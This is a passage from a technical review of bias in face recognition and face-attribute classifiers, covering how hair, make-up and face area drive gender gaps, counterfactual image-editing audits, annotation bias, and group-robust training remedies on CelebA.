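Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. Even these identified men more accurately than women on a balanced gallery. Training data cannot explain that result, so some of the gender gap must come from the photographs.

### Expression, pose, make-up and visible face

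Albiero and colleagues checked the usual suspects by removing images from the test sets. They kept only neutral expressions, then only heads tilted up or down by less than five degrees, then only foreheads free of hair and hats. For make-up they filtered the women's images and left the men's alone. This is how far women's d-prime lay below men's:

| Test set | All images | Neutral expression | Level head | Visible forehead | No make-up |
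|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH African-American | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.47 | not tested |
| MORPH Caucasian | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| Notre Dame | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| AFD | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.11 | not tested | 0.79 |

Make-up accounted for the largest share of the gap, between 22% and 37%. Without it, two photographs of the same woman looked more alike, but so did photographs of different women. Removing make-up therefore reduced false non-matches but increased false matches. Expression explained a little of the gap, and head tilt had no consistent effect.

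The forehead filter tested only part of hairstyle's effect, because hair also covers the ears, cheeks and jaw. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* measured the whole visible face. In MORPH, the face fills 25% to 45% of the cropped image for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. The researchers masked the outer parts of every image and paired each woman's photograph with a man's in which nearly the same pixels showed the face. After this matching, women's false non-match rate on African-American and Caucasian faces was equal to men's or slightly lower, but their false match rate was still higher. The network had been trained mostly on images of men.

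*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* attributes the gender gap to hairstyle, make-up, and the size and shape of the face. The evidence for face size and shape is weaker. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes tests with three-dimensional scans, in which researchers compared wide and narrow faces, equalised the spread of face heights, and matched 464 women's images with 464 men's on the ratio of width to height. None of these tests showed a visible change in the score distributions. Face size may matter mainly because hair and background fill more of the crop when the face is smaller.

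### Matching women and men on hair

That left women's higher false match rate unexplained. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues attribute it to differences in men's facial hair and baldness. According to their classifiers, 90% of the African-American men's images in MORPH and 70% of the Caucasian men's show facial hair, and some of the men are bald. Two different men often differ in beard or baldness, which lowers their similarity score and makes a false match less likely than between two women, who lack this extra source of difference.

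To test it, Bhatta and colleagues built a matched test set:

1. They removed all images of bald people.
2. They removed all images with facial hair.
3. For each woman's image, they looked for the man's image whose hair covered the most similar region. They kept the pair if the overlap was above 0.8.

They ran this on MORPH and on MFAD, a set of indoor portraits from Notre Dame, using the standard ArcFace network and one from the earlier experiments on gender-balanced training. The figures below are also d-primes, but here they measure the distance between women's scores and men's, so 0 means no gap.

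| Network and test set | Impostor gap, before and after | Genuine gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MORPH Caucasian | 0.246 → 0.185 | 0.208 → 0.004 |
| ArcFace, MORPH African-American | 0.509 → 0.129 | 0.283 → 0.003 |
| ArcFace, MFAD | 0.224 → 0.061 | 0.228 → 0.000 |
| Balanced training, MORPH Caucasian | 0.287 → 0.113 | 0.260 → 0.028 |
| Balanced training, MORPH African-American | 0.410 → 0.085 | 0.375 → 0.042 |
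| Balanced training, MFAD | 0.204 → 0.023 | 0.261 → 0.091 |

Between 11% and 39% of the impostor gap remained in five of the six rows, and three quarters remained in the sixth, ArcFace on Caucasian faces. If the distributions were normal and equally wide, and the threshold gave men one false match per 10,000 pairs, African-American women would have 6.6 false matches per 10,000 before matching and 1.7 afterwards. Caucasian women would go from 2.6 to 2.0.

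Before matching, the network with balanced training had a smaller gap than ArcFace in only two of the six comparisons. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in size and amount of training data, but it does not support the idea that balanced training closes the gap.

The impostor results for African-Americans are the most reliable. The researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size as the matched one, and the matched gaps were 18 to 20 standard deviations smaller than the average random gap. The genuine results are much less reliable. The matched Caucasian set has 684 images of 522 men, so few men appear twice, and the genuine gaps are only 0.8 to 2.3 standard deviations below the random average. The paper reports that all twelve results are more than one standard deviation away, which is a lenient threshold, but the result at 0.8 does not meet it.

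The matched set is also an unusual subset of MORPH. It keeps 2,127 of 56,245 images of African-American men, those with no detected beard and with hair that frames the face as a woman's does. Classifier errors also made the set smaller. In a check by hand, the software correctly labelled 81 of 100 clean-shaven Caucasian men, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. It rarely labelled bearded men as clean-shaven, so the set should contain few of them.

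### BA-test and the FairFace labels

Wu and Bowyer tried a similar approach on web photographs, using BA-test, their set of mostly frontal, evenly lit images. They drew the images from VGGFace2, which has no labels for race, age or gender, so they estimated these attributes with FairFace, a classifier trained on racially balanced data. FairFace gives each image a confidence score for each of two genders, nine age ranges and either four or seven racial categories. They chose the four-category version because finer categories, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian, are easy to confuse.

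They then gave each person the gender and race that FairFace had assigned to most of that person's images. This vote corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones, and it doesn't work for age, because people age between photographs. FairFace and a second age classifier disagreed on about 70,000 images. In three quarters of these, they disagreed about whether the person was under or over 30. After inspecting 2,000 of these images by hand, the researchers judged FairFace more accurate and corrected its obvious mistakes.

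In three older datasets balanced by headcount, the average brightness of an image ranged from below 10 to above 220. For BA-test, Wu and Bowyer kept only images with an average brightness between about 116 and 199, a head turned or tilted by no more than 20 degrees, and good scores on two quality measures. BA-test has 177,227 images of 8,321 people and is deliberately uneven in headcount, with 3,631 White men and 188 Black women.

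Controlling these factors did not shrink the gender gap for everyone. With the threshold set on White men, the false match rate of women divided by that of men in the same group was:

| Group | Older set, balanced by headcount | BA-test |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Asian | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Black | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Indian | 1.0 | 1.8 |

False match rates fell for every group except White men, whose rate was held fixed. But the rate fell much further for Black men than for Black women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's grew.

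Wu and Bowyer next paired images of women and men whose visible face areas had an overlap above 0.9, then also removed all men with facial hair. The table gives the distance between women's and men's genuine scores, first for an ArcFace network and then for one trained with MagFace, a loss that also trains the network to estimate image quality.

| Group | Original | Face area matched | Also without facial hair |
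|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.39 / 0.40 |
| Black | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Indian | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| White | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

Matching the visible part of the face between men and women cut the gender gap by about 24% on average, with reductions ranging from none for Indian faces to roughly 45% for Asian faces. Removing bearded men widened the gap again in all four groups, leaving it far above its original level for Black and Indian people.

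Finally, the researchers assembled a harder test from 90 people in each group, with five images of below-median quality per person. They used one threshold for everyone, set at one false match per 100,000 impostor pairs. Each cell gives the true positive rate in percent for women and then for men. Glint360K is a larger training set than MS1MV2.

| Network and training set | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
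|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace, ResNet-50, MS1MV2 | 65.0 / 79.8 | 85.6 / 86.8 | 86.8 / 90.8 | 76.7 / 86.2 |
| MagFace, ResNet-100, MS1MV2 | 81.6 / 94.4 | 91.0 / 94.2 | 96.0 / 96.1 | 89.4 / 96.6 |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100, MS1MV2 | 81.6 / 93.1 | 91.6 / 94.1 | 94.6 / 95.6 | 90.1 / 97.1 |
| ArcFace, ResNet-50, Glint360K | 81.2 / 93.0 | 93.4 / 93.8 | 94.9 / 93.7 | 92.7 / 95.8 |
| ArcFace, ResNet-100, Glint360K | 90.0 / 96.8 | 98.0 / 97.7 | 98.6 / 97.2 | 95.8 / 98.8 |

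The average gap is 11.6 points for Asian people and 6 for White people, but 1.4 for Black people and 0.5 for Indian people. With the best network, Black and Indian women have slightly higher true positive rates than the men, though each rate is based on 900 genuine pairs, so differences of a point or so could be chance. Groups with similar true positive rates can still differ in their rates of false matches.

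### Why the two studies disagree

Removing beards helped to close the gap in one study and widened it in the other. Several differences between them could produce this.

One difference between the two studies is how they define the face. Bhatta and colleagues excluded bearded men, then matched images by the region that head hair covered. The segmentation model in the BA-test study counts facial hair as skin, so some bearded men were counted as showing a lot of face even though their beards hid part of it.

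Beards may also affect results differently in the two kinds of photograph. Web photographs of a celebrity can span many years, with a beard in some and none in others. Such mixed pairs are often hard to match, so removing them would raise men's genuine scores and leave women's unchanged, which would widen the gap. Neither study tested this. Bhatta and colleagues warned that hairstyle might matter less in web photographs, where pose, lighting, expression and make-up vary more.

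Both studies also changed the test by selecting from existing photographs. Removing bearded men from a dataset also changes its mix of ages, poses and occasions, and BA-test had only 244 Indian men before any were removed. Bhatta and colleagues call their result a cause-and-effect explanation, which is a stronger claim than a matched subset can support. Editing only the hair in each photograph would be a stricter test.

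### Forty-seven attributes at once

*A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021), from the group that built the MAAD-Face dataset, compared faces with and without each of the dataset's 47 estimated attributes, including those for hair and beards. It tested the recognition networks FaceNet and ArcFace.

Some attributes, such as goatees, are rare, and error rates in a small sample can differ from those in a large one for reasons unrelated to the attribute. The researchers therefore drew random control groups, six the same size as the group with the attribute and six the same size as the group without it. If error rates differed by more than 10% between the two sizes of control group, the researchers rejected the result for that attribute.

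These are some of ArcFace's false non-match rates at the stricter of two fixed false match rates:

| Attribute | With it | Without it | Difference between control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 18.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Fringe | 13.9% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 13.0% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| No beard | 11.9% | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Male | 9.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Smiling | 8.5% | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Fully visible forehead | 7.5% | 15.1% | 0.9% |
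| Grey hair | 5.4% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Necktie | 4.7% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| Goatee (rejected) | 2.7% | 11.0% | 42.1% |

By this measure, a hat, a smile or a covered forehead makes more difference than gender. The gender gap also depends on the threshold. At the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, ArcFace erred slightly more on men (3.98%) than on women (3.82%).

Recognition tends to be more accurate when the face is uncovered, and less accurate when people have hats, glasses or fringes. Beards are an exception, because bearded people are recognised more accurately even though part of the face is covered. The study suggests that people keep their beards for a long time, so a network can use them for recognition. Hair colour had unexplained effects. Under FaceNet, blond people had a false non-match rate of 71.7%, against 53.0% for everyone else. The difference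 was much smaller under ArcFace, at 12.4% against 10.2%.

The control groups correct only for sample size. Neckties probably show a large advantage because people wear them in formal portraits, which are frontal and well lit. The paper considers this explanation but argues that the high validity score makes it hard to defend. This reasoning is mistaken because the control groups are random samples and do not match the lighting or pose of the necktie photographs. Neckties, beards and receding hairlines are also far more common on men, so the advantages measured for these attributes and for men partly reflect the same effect, which comparing one attribute at a time cannot separate.

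### A benchmark with self-reported labels

All these studies depended on a classifier to label at least some attributes. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) instead asked the people in the photographs to report their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Their dataset, FHIBE, which Sony's AI division published in *Nature*, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants agreed to this use of their images and were paid. They can withdraw at any time, and if they do, the developers try to replace their pictures.

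About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 6% from North America, whereas face datasets usually have more from North America. FHIBE also records hairstyle, facial hair, lighting and camera, and labels the face, hair and clothing pixel by pixel. Researchers could use it to match women and men on visible face or hair without estimating either. FHIBE records pronouns, which differ from the binary gender labels in older datasets, so results will not be exactly comparable.

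FHIBE's size limits what such a comparison could show. Divided by pronoun, age group, ancestry and skin tone, the dataset has 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Nine images make at most 36 pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Even a comparison of all women with all men would have only about 400 photographs if strict matching kept about 4% of the images, as it did for African-American men in the hairstyle study.

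## A smile classifier that responds to other attributes

Matching photographs of women and men on hair still compares different people. Editing one attribute of a face and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged would avoid this. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, using a smile classifier they had trained on CelebA. Adding make-up or a beard should not change the classifier's output if the mouth stays the same. The study is dated, since its faces measure only 128 by 128 pixels and current software can edit real photographs, but later audits use the same idea.

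### From a random code to an edited face

The method has four steps:

1. Denton and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on CelebA. Its generator G turns a code z, a list of 128 random numbers, into a face G(z).
2. They trained a second network, the encoder, to recover the code from a generated face. The encoder then estimated codes for real CelebA photographs, which have attribute labels.
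3. For each attribute, they took the codes of 800 photographs with it and 800 without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction d for the attribute is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and has length 1.
4. They generated random faces, added d to each code, generated the faces again and ran the smile classifier on both versions.

The first measure is the average change in the smile score f, which runs from 0 to 1:

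$$S_f(d)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(z+d))-f(G(z))\big]$$

If an edit raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.56, the sensitivity is 0.06. Rises and falls cancel out in this average. A change from 0.90 to 0.95 also counts as much as one from 0.48 to 0.53, although only the second crosses the threshold of 0.5. The other measure therefore counts changed decisions. With y = 1 for "smiling", the share of smiles gained is

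$$S_y^{0\to1}(d)=P\big(y(G(z+d))=1 \mid y(G(z))=0\big)$$

The share of smiles lost has the same form, with 0 and 1 exchanged.

### Smiles that appeared and vanished

The table shows how often adding an attribute changed the classifier's decision. Smiles lost are a percentage of the faces it first labelled smiling, and smiles gained are a percentage of the faces it first labelled not smiling. The last two columns give the percentage of real photographs, with and without the attribute, that have CelebA's "smiling" label.

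| Attribute added | Smiles lost | Smiles gained | Smiling, with attribute | Smiling, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 59% | 40% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% | 62% | 42% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% | 52% | 37% |
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% | 50% | 51% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% | 41% | 51% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 34% | 51% |

The paper's table of results doesn't include the last two columns, but they can be calculated from its error rates. The total error is the average of the false positive rate and the share of smiles the classifier misses, weighted by the proportions of non-smiling and smiling faces. For heavy make-up, the total error is 9.80%, the false positive rate is 19.05% and the share of missed smiles is 4.10%, so the share of smiling faces is (19.05 − 9.80) / (19.05 − 4.10) = 62%.

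In all six rows, the edit moved the classifier's decisions towards the answer that is more common among real photographs with the attribute, even for "young", where the association is tiny (49.6% against 51.4%).

The classifier's errors on real photographs are mostly consistent with it responding to other attributes. It wrongly detected a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without it. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% on faces without it. A classifier that had learned to treat heavy make-up as a sign of smiling would produce this pattern of more false smiles and fewer missed ones. On young faces, the classifier made both kinds of error less often, so the photographs give no clear support for the age result.

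A step of length 1 might change a goatee a lot and age only slightly, so the rates do not rank the attributes by importance. The smallest rates may also be noise, because the classifier gave the opposite label to about 2% of the faces that Denton and colleagues generated from codes between those of two "smiling" faces.

The researchers chose not to edit CelebA's "male" attribute because doing so would change a set of features that people read as signs of gender. They did not want to endorse the idea that men and women should look a certain way.

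By varying the test image, the experiment can show what the classifier responds to. It can't establish that the imbalance in CelebA caused the response, because the training data stayed the same.

### Whether the mouth stayed the same

The generator was also trained on CelebA, where people with heavy make-up smile more often. Moving an image along the make-up direction could therefore also lift the corners of the mouth, and then even a classifier that ignored make-up would change its decisions.

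To reduce this risk, Denton and colleagues made smiling equally common in the two sets of photographs that define each direction, so smiling does not help the linear classifier tell the sets apart. They balanced gender in the same way, so that the direction for make-up would not simply turn men into women.

This balancing leaves several problems. The smile label is only yes or no, and annotators do not always agree on it. Even if half of the people in each set have the label, one set could contain broader smiles. The balancing also applied only to the directions, while the generator learned from the imbalanced data. Make-up edits sometimes added or removed a beard or changed hair length. Editing "high cheekbones" visibly moved the mouth, and Denton and colleagues discounted that result. For attributes such as "young" and heavy make-up, they judged by eye that the expression stayed the same,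 and left a test with independent raters for later work.

A mouth movement too small to notice could change the classifier's decisions. Suppose that half of the faces smile, and that an edit raises the mouth evidence by 0.4, a tenth of the distance between the averages for unsmiling and smiling faces. The invented classifier from the beginning of the report, which judges only the mouth, would then change 9.7% of its "not smiling" decisions to "smiling", compared with the 12.4% measured for heavy make-up. Mouth movement probably isn't the whole explanation, because the error rates on real photographs do not depend on the generator, but how much it explains is unknown.

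In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) object that the edits ignore which attributes cause others. Ageing turns hair grey, so in their view a valid edit for age should change the hair too. Their method uses a causal graph of the attributes to change one attribute, update everything downstream of it and keep the rest. This suits an auditor who wants to know how a classifier treats people as they age, but testing whether wrinkles alone affect the classifier requires keeping the hair the same. The method also depends on having the right causal graph.

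### Different labels for the same expression

The classifier could also have learned its cues from how annotators labeled the images. If they label a faint smile "smiling" on a woman and "not smiling" on a man, make-up will predict the label even if women and men smile equally often. The smiling shares in the table above are calculated from labels, so differences between them could come from inconsistent labeling or from real differences in how often people smile.

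Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for such differences in datasets of facial expressions. They compared faces by action units, a standard coding of muscle movements. One unit raises the cheeks and another pulls up the corners of the lips, and together they define a happy expression. If the labels are unbiased, women and men with the same action units should have the label "happy" equally often. Chen and Joo detected the units with OpenFace, a software package. These are the shares labelled "happy" among faces with both units:

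| Dataset | Origin | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet, labelled by people | web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

All three differences in the web datasets are statistically significant, but neither difference in the laboratory datasets is. But the laboratory datasets have only about 1,000 images each, too few to rule out a bias as large as the one in the web data. In KDEF, even a gap of 6.7 points could be due to chance.

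Anger showed the reverse pattern. Among AffectNet faces with a lowered brow, 28.7% of men and 11.2% of women were labeled "angry". This evidence is weaker because OpenFace was less accurate on men's brows (85.4%) than on women's (92.8%) until Chen and Joo set a separate threshold for each gender.

For the lip corners, OpenFace was about equally accurate on men (88.7%) and women (88.5%). Chen and Joo conclude that any remaining gap in the labels must come from the annotators, but a gap could also appear without annotation bias if women smile more often in the photographs. Suppose that 60% of women and 40% of men smile, that the software is right 88.5% of the time for everyone, and that the annotators never make a mistake. Among faces where the software detects a smile, 92.0% of the women and 83.7% of the men would really be smiling. That gap of 8.3 points is about as large as the gaps in the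 web data. It would disappear in KDEF, where everyone posed the same expressions.

Some of the measured bias could therefore be detection error. Biased annotation is still plausible, because observers in psychological research cited by Chen and Joo rated women's faces as happier than men's at the same smile intensity.

Chen and Joo also tested how the labels affect a classifier. They trained one on ExpW and tested it on CFD images in which 36.3% of both women and men were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men "happy", a gap of 5.7 points. They then changed labels at random until women and men with the same action units were labelled "happy" equally often. A classifier trained on the new labels had a gap of 0.5 points.

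The second classifier was trained on different photographs as well as different labels, with 3,000 images for every combination of gender and action units. The experiment suggests that removing the association between gender and the label also removes the gap, but it does not show whether annotators created that association. In a later series of five runs, the gap without any correction averaged 5.9 points with a spread of 3.5, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence for its exact size.

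Changing labels may be undesirable, so Chen and Joo also proposed an extra loss that trains the network to represent faces with the same action units more similarly. It reduced the average gap from 5.9 to 0.6 points, while four methods that remove learned associations left gaps of between 2.9 and 7.6 points.

Chen and Joo did not examine CelebA, where Ramaswamy and colleagues had seen no sign that the smile labels depend on gender. Annotation bias also fits poorly with the age result. In the web datasets, younger people were generally more likely to be labelled "happy" for the same action units. Training on such labels would make a classifier predict more smiles on young faces, but the edit towards "young" removed more smile predictions than it added.

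### Audits with newer editing software

In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) change a face's latent code step by step to move a classifier's score until its decision flips. Other models then estimate which attributes changed. For CelebA classifiers of age, attractiveness and gender, the main changes included make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. Goldwasser and Hooker also flipped the decisions of a smile classifier, but did not estimate which attributes changed because they considered smiling straightforward. The estimates can miss attributes without labels. An edit made to flip a gender decision clearly shortened the person's hair, but CelebA has no label for hair length.

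*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) uses adversarial images instead of generators, because generators can carry false associations into the edited images. Adversarial images leave the essential content of the picture unchanged.

Other audits edit real photographs using written instructions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes race and gender, with instructions to keep the expression, pose, clothing and background. It then shows a model two versions of the same photograph and makes it choose between them in questions about income, education and perceived safety.

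Image editors do not reliably follow such instructions. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on about a million images and found an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Flux-Dev made more than 60, and the others made between 14 and 28. For example, a request for a bob cut often also turned the hair brown. All six editors made more unrequested changes to images of men, especially dark-skinned men, so an auditor could mistake uneven editing for bias in the classifier.

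These counts are estimates, since the model that tracked the changes agreed with human annotators only about 80% of the time. It tracked hair, beards, hats, glasses and head position, but not the mouth. Nair and colleagues also left out edits of expression and make-up because these are hard to judge. It is therefore still unknown how often current editors alter a smile by accident.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to turn women into men and men into women in photographs from LFW and CelebA. Five annotators judged each pair of original and edited photographs, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three annotators approved. This left 144 of 632 LFW pairs and 230 of 720 CelebA pairs.

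A smile classifier trained on LFW labelled the two versions differently in 18.06% of the surviving LFW pairs, or about 26. In some of those pairs, the smile itself may have changed. A second panel found that smiling, blond hair and grey hair stayed the same in 93.75% of cases, on average across the three attributes. If hair colour never changed, the smile could have changed in as many as 18.75% of the pairs. The true figure is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the average.

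Jung and colleagues then trained the classifier to give the same output for a photograph and its edited version. The share of decisions changed by the edit fell from 18.06% to 9.20%, but the gap in error rates between women and men rose slightly, from 7.66 to 8.74 percentage points. They attribute this to features such as hair length, which differ between women and men in the dataset but which the edit may leave unchanged. A classifier that can no longer use the edited features may rely more on the others. For example, after their CelebA classifier for blond hair had the same training, changing hair length flipped 20.4% of its decisions, up from 15.3%.

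## Hair colour and gender in CelebA, and the remedies tested on them

Blond hair is also the standard test case for methods that aim to stop a face classifier from relying on an associated attribute. The task is to decide whether a CelebA photograph shows a blond person. Gender is a strong cue, because 24% of the women in the training set have the label "blond", compared with 2% of the men. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the sizes of the four groups:

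| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 network on these images without any correction. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, compared with the 86.7% it would have scored by always answering "not blond". But it classified only 41.1% of the blond men in the test images correctly. In the training images it classified at least 99.9% of them correctly, so it had memorised those men without learning to recognise most new ones.

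As with smiles, a classifier that uses gender adds the log-odds of the label within each gender to the evidence from the image. For "blond", these log-odds are ln(22,880/71,629) = −1.14 for women and ln(1,387/66,874) = −3.88 for men. The image evidence must therefore favour "blond" by about 3 to 1 before the classifier gives a woman that label, and by 48 to 1 for a man.

### Dropping and weighting images

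Subsampling keeps every image in the smallest group and randomly selects the same number from each of the other groups. On CelebA this leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. In this subset, hair colour is independent of gender, and half of the people are blond.

Weighting keeps all the images. It uses the same inverse-size factor as Linghu and colleagues, here N/(4·n_g) for a group with n_g of the N training images. An image of a blond man gets a weight of 162,770 / (4 × 1,387) = 29.3, and one of a non-blond woman gets 0.57. One image of a blond man therefore counts as much as 52 of non-blond women, and each group makes up a quarter of the total weight. Drawing training images from each group with equal probability has the same effect on average.

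Both remedies require hair colour and gender labels for every training image. Neither needs to know anyone's gender once the classifier is in use.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Equal weights for groups need not lead to equal errors, because some groups are harder to classify than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

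$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss of group g. Jumping from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the group weights q_g gradually:

1. Start with equal weights that add up to 1.
2. Pick a group at random, then an image from that group, and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
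4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this image, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for blond men and 0.1 for another group, and η is 0.01. After 100 updates for each group, the weight on blond men relative to the other group has grown by a factor of e^1.9, or about 6.7. The growth slows as the network gets better at classifying blond men.

Group DRO needs the same labels as weighting. For small groups, accuracy tends to be much lower on new images than on training images, so an optional adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training images in the group. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%.

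### Why large networks undo the weights

With ordinary settings, group DRO did no better than standard training. It helped only with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms, penalising large parameters a thousand times more strongly than usual and stopping training after one pass through the data.

| Settings | Method | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images | Average, test images |
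|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | group DRO | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty | standard | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Strong penalty | group DRO | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| One pass | standard | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
| One pass | group DRO | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has little left to improve. Regularisation forces the network to make some training errors, and the training method determines which ones. Standard training sacrifices accuracy on blond men, which group DRO avoids.

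Fixed weights fail for a related reason. Let z be the log-odds that the classifier assigns to the right answer. For a confident classifier, the loss is about e^(−z), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as lowering z by ln w, which is 3.4 for a blond man. Once a network without a penalty classifies every training image correctly, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores. As z grows, a fixed difference of 3.4 matters less. For a linear classifier that can separate the training data perfectly, the final decision boundary does not depend on the weights.

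Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that this boundary tends to follow the cue because a network able to fit all its training images is biased towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest. Suppose a cue fails on 100 of 10,000 images, 50 from each of two rare groups, while the feature that really defines the label is too unclear to use in 5% of images. A network that uses the cue has to memorise 100 images, and one that uses the real feature has to memorise 500. Weighting changes neither number. Subsampling to 50 images per group leaves 200 images. The cue fails on 100 of these and the real feature on about 10, so using the real feature now requires less memorisation.

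They proved a version of this for a simplified linear model and then tested it on CelebA. With weighted training, a very narrow ResNet-10 network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images misclassified more than 60%. After subsampling, a wide network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. The subsampled set contains the same 1,387 blond men as the full set, so the improvement must come from removing other people's images, which changed both the association between hair colour and gender and the overall share of blond people.

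### How much careful tuning achieves

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the remedies under equal conditions in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate and penalty, then chose the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. This selection requires gender labels for those images. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs on CelebA.

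| Method | Gender labels for training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Subsampling by hair colour only | no | 79.9% ± 3.3 |
| Weighting by hair colour only | no | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| Weighting by group | yes | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

Standard training reached 79.7%, almost twice the 41.1% reported in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues had also compared models chosen by their worst-group performance, but they searched far fewer settings, and standard training reached only 47.8%. Group DRO gains about 7 points over a well-tuned baseline, instead of more than 40.

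This result depends on the validation labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets of images and text, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. Methods that use no gender labels in training therefore still need some for tuning. Subsampling by group had the smallest drop and took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

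### Refitting only the last layer

A network that relies on a cue may still have learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background was associated with the type of bird. A network trained on these photographs had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

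Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces only that layer:

1. Train the whole network on all the training images in the usual way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score, and freeze the rest.
3. Take validation images, which the network has not trained on, and subsample them to equal groups. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, so this gives 728 images.
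4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Repeat with ten random subsets and average the results.

On CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 91.3%. It needs gender labels only for the validation images, which other methods already use for tuning. Because it takes little compute, researchers can also try it on other small groups, such as older faces.

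Refitting can help even when the held-out images are not balanced by group, which led some researchers to call it a free lunch. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They found that refitting gave large improvements when the held-out images were better balanced by group than the training images, and none when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that training squeezes the features of each class together and that unseen images avoid this effect.

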